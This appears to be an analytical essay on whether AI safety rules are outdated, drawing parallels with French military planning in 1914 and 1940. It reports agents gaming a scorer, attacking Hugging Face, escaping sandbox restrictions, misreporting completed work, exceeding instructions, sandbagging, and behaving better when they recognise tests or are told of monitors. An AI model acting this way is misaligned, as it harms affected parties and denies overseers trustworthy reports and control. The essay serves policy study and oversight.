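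GPT-5 may have been an exception, though. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total. If so, a compute threshold will still identify the companies advancing the frontier, which makes it a reasonable way to decide whom to watch, though it is much worse for deciding which models are dangerous.

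The EU can correct its threshold more easily than the American states can. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary, for example because of algorithmic improvements. The Commission can also designate a model below the line on other criteria (text reproduced by Hannes Snellman). A developer above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). California's Department of Technology has to make a yearly assessment, according to Latham & Watkins, but it can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature has to pass.

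InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed capability limits based instead on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The same improvements allowed GPT-5 to do more with less compute, so the limits would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

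### Testing one model before release

New York's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. OpenAI likewise requires its safeguards for the High level to be in place before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases internally".

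A 2023 chatbot could do little harm until people outside the company used it, and one copy behaved much like another, so testing a single model shortly before release was a reasonable check. Even so, METR found that developers' policies usually also called for evaluations during training and after release.

In July 2026, many of the agents OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on their tasks. About 700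 of them joined the attack, most often to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

A check at release would have come too late, because the harm occurred during testing. The main model involved was internal, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Under California's SB 53, large developers must report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a report to the state would hardly have stopped the agents.

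Numbers matter too. Suppose that one agent in a thousand would start something like the message board. In a hundred separate test runs, the chance of seeing nothing is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one starts it is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70 per cent. Other agents may then join in something that they would never have begun alone. (The rate is invented, and the calculation treats the agents as independent until the first one acts.)

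The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May. It did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The incident was not isolated. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

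OpenAI changed its practice before any law required it to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes stronger isolation, much wider monitoring and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. Staff who cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

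These measures did not prevent another escape. In September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models.

A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI wants to apply it during training, well before deployment, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Aircraft engineers have a much better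 idea of how a wing can fail than AI developers have of how a new model can fail.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI now also thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

These steps deal well with the timing of tests, but less clearly with groups of agents. One possible answer is to assess a whole company. METR did this in a pilot that examined the agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue operations but could not protect those operations well against a determined shutdown. METR was looking in roughly the right place several months before the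 Hugging Face attack.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Any rule that relies on evaluations assumes that a model behaves in tests much as it will in use. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Evaluators of the 2022–24 models worried mostly that they would miss an ability because they had prompted the model poorly. Those models seldom showed signs of recognising a test, so good behaviour in tests was reasonable evidence of good behaviour in use.

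In September 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published a study with OpenAI called *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The researchers trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to consider written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the model's rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

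But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert behaviour fell if the models were aware of a test and rose if they were unaware. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

This can seriously mislead an evaluator. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of tasks that it thinks are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, the evaluator sees a violation in 2 per cent of them. If the next version recognises 95 per cent, the figure falls to 0.25 per cent. The model appears eight times safer, yet it breaks the rule as often as before in real use. (These rates are invented too.)

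GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected. This does not show that Astra does so without being told to, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

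Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly knew they were in an evaluation, since they were trying to fool its scorer. Evaluations also still find faults. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission.

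Evaluations are still useful, but a bad result is now stronger evidence than a good one. A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, but it has little reason to fake dishonesty.

To allow for this, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Evaluators can also make tests more like ordinary work. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra after release whenever it uses tools, which provides evidence that tests cannot provide.

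### Reading the model's reasoning

The assumption that people can monitor a model's written reasoning is newer than the others, because reasoning models appeared only in late 2024. It appears mostly in company practice. OpenAI monitors a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and the company's framework for managing risk depends partly on how much the reasoning reveals.

In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) explains why this worked. In an ordinary language model, information passes once through a stack of layers, each of which applies its own calculations. If a problem takes more steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write text and read it back in. Much of a long chain of reasoning therefore has to appear in words. Those words may be incomplete or misleading, but people could learn more from them than from the model's parameters.

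The Hugging Face investigation shows how valuable records of agents' reasoning can be. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, from which they learned why agents had joined the attack. The action logs alone would have shown an attack on another company, and investigators might easily have guessed that the agents wanted to steal something.

OpenAI says in its safety overview that this kind of monitoring has become harder. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. Gizmodo quotes a finding from Astra's system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, that merely mentioning a monitor could make Astra shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI found no evidence of messages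 hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

A change in design could make the problem worse. Kahn reports that part of Astra uses a "looped" structure, which sends information through the same block of layers several times without producing any text between passes. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, so companies have a strong commercial reason to use them.

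Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the design. Nobody has shown publicly that looping caused Astra's decline. Several experts Kahn consulted worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

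OpenAI's staff largely agree on what is at stake. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying that this monitoring "has no good substitute now". The assumption still holds for much of what current models do, but it holds less well with each new model.

Some revisions aim to preserve people's ability to monitor a model through its chain of thought. OpenAI's training guidelines say that automatic graders should not see the chain of thought. If a grader punished a model for writing that it intended to cheat, the model might learn to stop writing it and cheat anyway. Kokotajlo wants an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. OpenAI has proposed that the test for passing its first capability limit focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

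Other revisions prepare for the monitoring of a model's written reasoning to fail. OpenAI has added classifiers that inspect activity inside the model at every token, so they do not depend on what the model writes. It also says its results show the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. It is still uncertain how well such methods work on a model that tries to evade them.

### The lists of dangers

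AI safety frameworks must specify which dangers they cover, and the lists can differ even within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that improves itself. According to the Aesop Academy (2026), the company's newer governance framework covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories a year earlier.

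A short list of dangerous subjects suited models that mostly answered questions. The obvious worry was what a model might tell a malicious person, and specialists could name the subjects where expert help would do the most damage. A list also gives evaluators something definite to test, which a general instruction to prevent harm doesn't.

The lists covered the events of 2026 fairly well. Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber-security, a category the framework had named in advance. The Hugging Face attack was a cyber-attack by agents outside their developer's control, and the lists already had labels for both cyber-attacks and loss of control. But neither label described how the attack happened. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and most of them followed others into the attack. A company that looked only for malicious users or for a single model seeking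 power could easily have missed it.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a fault outside the main list. OpenAI withheld the model for being dishonest about completed work and habitually exceeding instructions, although neither fault is among the three tracked categories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal part of business. This approach is probably healthier than releasing whatever the company's framework does not forbid.

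The European list of systemic risks is deliberately open. The definition quoted by Pinsent Masons includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". The recital that accompanies Article 51, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives examples without limiting the risks to them. This openness makes it harder for a developer to know when it has looked hard enough for risks.

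A law can also define danger by the size of the harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The draft would block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures, but ties them to particular kinds of incident. A limit based on harm could cover a danger nobody has listed, but someone would still have to estimate the harm in advance, largely from evaluations.

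### Revising company policies and the law

Companies can rewrite their safety frameworks faster than legislatures can amend statutes, but they can also weaken those frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, with a version that relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of planned safety work. The new version dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

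Anthropic could argue that a pause by one company achieves little if others carry on. But that reasoning makes each company's safeguards depend partly on what its least careful rival does. This dependence is the best argument for common rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI both now make it. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for mandatory national regulation based on capability.

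On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the outline's proposals. Developers would have to assess risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally, and the government could block models that independent testers found unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor.

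Several of these proposals would move the legal checks from release to training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack happened. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Under its February policy, Anthropic can decide for itself whether to make such delays.

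Critics think the outline is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body early that year. Until Congress acts, most of the changes that followed the attack on Hugging Face remain voluntary.

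## Whether the military cases apply to AI safety rules

The Maginot Line is an obvious comparison for AI safety rules, but nobody seems to have defended the comparison at length. The nearest published argument, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), does not discuss armies. It argues that current policy assumes AI improves mainly because developers scale up pre-training. The EU's compute threshold and American export controls on advanced chips both depend on this assumption. The assumption held for several years and suited regulators, who could see which companies were scaling up by tracking their chips and electricity.

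With the French cases added, the argument would go like this:

1. The French armies of 1914 and 1940 failed because they had prepared for the previous war.
2. AI safety rules depend on features of today's language models.
3. Later AI systems will lack some of those features.
4. Rules that no longer fit will fail as the French preparations did, suddenly and before anyone can correct them.

If all four premises hold, the rules will fail badly. Each of them is only partly true.

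### Opposite lessons from 1914 and 1940

The first premise conflates two different mistakes. In 1940 Gamelin had committed his reserve on the basis of a single forecast, and his army expected the Germans to pause at the Meuse as they would have in 1918. That is a reason for people who write AI rules not to stake everything on the latest pattern continuing. In 1914 the French army had reports from Manchuria of what howitzers had done at Port Arthur, but it still sent infantry forward without a bombardment, partly because of a theory about why France had lost in 1870. The 1914 case suggests paying more attention to present models and being suspicious of general theories about what AI must be like.

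Shapira, in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, says AI companies are too attached to present models. Their safety teams put a model through test scenarios, draw conclusions about its "personality", and expect those conclusions to remain useful as models grow more powerful. He calls this psychoanalysis and expects it to collapse with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the people running the industry got their ideas from bad science fiction and from methods that predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

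Those earlier methods relied on reinforcement learning alone. The program had a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and adjusted it over tens of millions of trials to favour moves that had brought it closer to its goal. DeepMind's programs learned to play video games and Go this way. Much of the early theory about dangerous AI concerned agents of this kind. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips does terrible things along the way because its designers never told it what to avoid. Brown, who takes the point from another blogger, objects that this kind of learning needs far too much data to work in the real world, which is so large and varied.

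The early theory was too pessimistic in one respect. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, prominent researchers were still debating in 2019 whether an AI could ever learn to understand human values, since a program that learned by playing against itself had no obvious way to do so. Pre-training on human writing largely solved that problem, but a model can understand what people want without acting on it.

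Dropping the older theory altogether would also have been a mistake. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to get better scores. They pursued the score the developer rewarded instead of the work it should measure. A theorist of the 2010s would have recognised this problem, but a researcher in 2023 who had studied only chatbots could easily have missed it.

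Evidence alone doesn't settle such disputes. *The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that what a test result means for safety depends on theoretical assumptions that people usually leave unstated. People who disagree about those assumptions will therefore disagree about what the result means, much as officers could draw opposite lessons from Manchuria. One partial remedy is to write down before a test which result would change the plan.

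### How far the rules depend on language models

The second premise is true of some rules but hardly true of others. Compute thresholds and monitoring of written reasoning depend heavily on how language models work. A duty to report serious incidents would apply to almost any technology.

Most tests also rely on the model staying the same after release. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once a developer freezes the parameters, the model learns nothing permanent from its conversations, so results from before release still apply to the model that people use. If a model kept learning, its test results would gradually go out of date.

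The table compares four kinds of rule under two possible changes.

| Rule | If models keep learning after release | If AI stops reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Unclear when training ends | Works if dangerous AI still needs a lot of compute |
| Test before release | Result goes out of date | Still possible, but harder to interpret |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Still works | Fails |
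| Incident reporting | Still works | Still works |

The problem in the first cell is legal as well as technical. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether all the computing used to run such a model would count as training. If it did, a fairly weak model could eventually cross the threshold just because many people used it.

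In *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?*, Kind raises a worry that matches the right-hand column, that monitoring the chain of thought will not work on a system that doesn't use natural language. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first...*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is more hopeful about other methods, because tests that look only at behaviour can run on any kind of AI and researchers could repeat many existing experiments on a new kind. But such tests can still mislead, as in the post's example of a personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models but predicts nothing about a different kind of system.

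Companies try to protect themselves against the failure of any one method by using several at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether those methods fail independently, because layers add little safety if the same conditions defeat all of them. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses have the same cause, such as a model that can tell when someone is watching. All three then fail together in at least 5 per cent of cases, about fifty times as many. (The rates are invented.)

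Several precautions in the French plan for the Ardennes depended on one estimate of how fast the Germans would arrive, so they could all fail if that estimate was wrong. A company that relies on tests, a model's written reasoning and automatic graders should likewise check whether a model that recognises when it is being tested could defeat all three.

### Scaled-up language models or something else

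In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak predicted that within two to four years AI would reach the technical level of artificial general intelligence, roughly human ability across most kinds of thinking. He assumed that such systems would be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current models. If so, much of what researchers learn now will carry over. He also doubts that safety methods that show no sign of working today will work later.

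Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that would learn as the brain does, argues in "Foom & Doom" (2025) that the most dangerous AI will come from a method nobody has found yet. He thinks it might need so little computing power that a small group could go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence very quickly. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, also denies that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn to predict how the world will respond to their actions and plan accordingly, but he does not share Byrnes's fear of catastrophe.

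Byrnes's forecast, if correct, would be by far the worst for current rules. Training would use too little compute to reach any compute threshold, a small group might fall outside rules written for large companies, and there would be few intermediate systems to learn from.

Current tests can't show who is right. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation can establish that a model has at least a certain ability, but can't establish an upper limit or reliably forecast what future models will be able to do.

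So far the evidence supports Barak. The changes that have strained the rules since 2023, including reasoning models, groups of agents and looped designs, all came from developers modifying language models. But they also show that rules can go out of date without a new kind of AI. Testing a single copy before release suited the chatbots of 2023 much better than it suits the agents of 2026, which were developed directly from them.

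More capable models could cause problems for today's safety rules even if model design barely changes. Jan Leike, who leads a team at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. People can check most of a model's work while they understand it, but they may not always understand it. The French instruction of 1936 is a warning because it allowed for a faster battle but not for an enemy who would not pause at all.

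Shapira thinks the details of today's AI will have no more bearing on a mature superintelligence than the details of how transistors work have on the behaviour of a modern computer program. This prediction is hard to test in advance. But he accepts that studying present models helps to predict the next couple of generations, and rules that work for two generations are worth having if someone replaces them in time.

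Present models could also affect their successors directly. The Alignment Forum post *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk if the first...* lists several alternatives to language models, including systems that store what they learn in a growing memory and systems developed step by step under the guidance of other AIs. If language models help build these, a badly aligned one could sabotage the work, so rules for language models would matter even if a forecast like Byrnes's is right. However, the post notes that better-aligned models might also bring their successors sooner.

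### Time to correct mistakes

The fourth premise is that the rules would fail suddenly, as the French preparations did. France's major wars had come decades apart, whereas AI developers deploy new models every few months and can see what goes wrong. They also build "model organisms", models with a deliberate fault such as a hidden goal, to test whether their safety methods detect it.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job in December 2025, concludes that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. According to Transformer, he thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because building one takes too much capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. If Byrnes is right, all three reasons could fail together. Michael Howard advised putting quick correction ahead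 of accurate prediction, and whether that can work for AI depends largely on whether progress stays continuous.

Quick evidence also helps only if institutions can use it. Barak points out that commercial aviation took fifty years to cut its death rate per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold, even though airlines had strong reasons to prevent crashes. He does not expect AI developers to have that long.

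Legislators have already corrected one outdated law, the EU's AI Act. Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* that the EU first designed the Act mainly around deployed systems. When powerful general-purpose models became the centre of attention, lawmakers added provisions for them at the last minute, including the compute threshold. Leicht uses the story to ask when it is too early to regulate a fast-moving technology. It also shows that lawmakers can change direction, but the threshold they added soon began to look dated too, when reasoning models appeared.

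Huijts writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act generally leaves out internal research models and testing before a product reaches the market, so an incident in a developer's test environment may fall outside it. The Commission can amend the compute threshold on its own, but closing this gap would probably take new legislation.

Being able to revise a plan doesn't guarantee a better one. Gamelin revised his in March 1940 and sent his best reserve further from Sedan. Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped a promise to pause. In this respect, AI rules and the French army differ less than they seem to.

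### The adaptive opponent

Germany studied the French defences and chose a way round them. It is less clear who does this to an AI safety rule.

Some people who want to misuse AI will certainly try to get around its safety rules. Barak notes that someone who seriously wants to build a biological weapon won't give up if a model refuses to help. They can combine published information, human assistance and partial answers from AI. He therefore considers detection more important than refusal for the most dangerous uses. An attacker has to get past refusals only once but has to avoid detection every time.

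Suppose, for illustration, that each disguised request has a 2 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer and the same chance of alerting a monitor. After a hundred independent requests, the attacker has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer, and the developer has the same chance of at least one alert. An alert that arrives after the answer is useful only if someone can still stop the attacker. Detection also requires companies to watch their users, which Barak acknowledges conflicts with privacy.

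Companies can adapt to rules too. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to keep a model just below a compute threshold, especially where the law is unclear about how to count compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* adds that thresholds could push companies towards more efficient but less transparent models, or towards countries with laxer rules. But the comparison with the German army is weak, because regulators can inspect and fine companies, and some of the largest have asked for common rules.

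Researchers disagree most about whether AI systems themselves count as opponents. Some fear that a model will knowingly deceive its developers to protect its own goals, and others think such behaviour mostly reflects the experiments that produce it. This dispute matters less for designing tests than it seems to, because if a developer keeps training a model until it passes a test, the model may only get better at recognising the test. The result can look much like an opponent finding a way round a defence, even if the model has no intention of defeating anyone.

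### Practices that would survive a wrong forecast

Four practices could help whether later systems resemble language models or not. All of them have costs.

Rule-makers could record the assumptions behind each rule, which measurements would show that those assumptions had changed, and when someone will next check. When governments introduced compute thresholds, post-training used very little of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers thought it used 10 to 20 per cent. If a note written in 2023 had called for a review once post-training passed 5 per cent, that review would probably have been prompted by then, though it is easy to choose that figure with hindsight.

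Companies rarely publish such ratios, so the information is hard to get. Regular reviews also give lobbyists more chances to weaken a rule. If a rule expires unless legislators renew it, a deadlock will end it, so it is safer to keep the old rule in force until they agree on a new one.

General Prételat's 1938 map exercise closely predicted the German march to the Meuse, but the army did not change its strategy. In an exercise for AI safety rules, one team might play a model that recognises when it is being tested, or a company that trains just below the legal limit. The people in charge would then have to respond to the findings in writing and say what they will change. Bank regulators began to rely on similar stress tests after the 2008 financial crisis, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes borrowing their methods for advanced AI.

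Exercises take up scarce specialists' time, and they show what could happen but not how likely it is. A staff that rewrote its plan after every alarming exercise would never finish it. Exercises with real agents can also cause harm, as the attack on Hugging Face during a test showed.

Gamelin told Churchill that he had no strategic reserve. A regulator could keep one by leaving, say, a tenth of its technical staff without a permanent assignment, free to work on whatever problem appeared. Companies could do the same with computing power. Barak wants them to always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of it to safety research, monitoring and protective measures, which would at least give them something to redirect in an emergency.

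A reserve looks like waste in a quiet year, so its budget is easy to cut. Governments find a reserve especially hard to keep because they have few people with the necessary skills, and any specialist held in reserve can't work on the rules already in force.

Meir Finkel's list of what helps an army recover includes a quick way to collect lessons from the front and pass them on. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes a similar system of incident reporting for AI, in which whoever finds a problem reports it to a coordinator, who alerts those who must defend against it. To be useful, the system would have to cover internal testing, where much of the trouble of 2026 began.

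Detailed incident reports can help attackers, and companies may worry about lawsuits. A company that searches hard for incidents will also report more of them, so it may look more dangerous than a careless rival. Huijts notes that agreements between rivals on the pace of AI development could break EU competition law if they restrict innovation or keep newcomers out, although careful discussions of common safety standards may be lawful.

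### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a more basic change, in which the law would cover the large companies at the frontier of AI, whatever kind of model each one builds. For example, the rules might apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. They estimate that only five to ten American firms produce the most advanced systems.

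California's SB 1047, the broader bill that preceded SB 53, shows how a rule based on training compute could have missed a capable model. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it. A rule based on a company's spending would still have covered OpenAI.

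This approach also avoids some questions about counting. Developers often restart failed training runs from an earlier point, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. It is unclear whether the computing wasted in failed runs or used to write the data should count. If one model designs a much more efficient successor, a law would have to say whether the successor inherits its status. States might answer these questions differently, so the rules could cover a model in one state but not in another.

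Rules for companies can also cover activities that have little to do with any particular model, such as protecting secret training methods or watching for sabotage by employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of regulation, for now, is arguably to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A regulator with ongoing access to a few companies would probably notice a change in methods sooner than one that waited for models to cross a threshold.

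The approach gives officials more discretion, because general duties on a company are vaguer than a number. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected expression. Precise duties and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but the more precise the duties are, the more often lawmakers will have to update them.

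Company-based rules are also designed for a particular scenario, in which dangerous AI comes from organisations that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This fairly describes how companies build the leading language models today. But the assumption would be false if a small group found the cheap method that Byrnes expects, and it is already doubtful for small distilled models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and for particular uses should keep a smaller role. Those rules would not depend on how much a small group had spent, though the group might still escape them.
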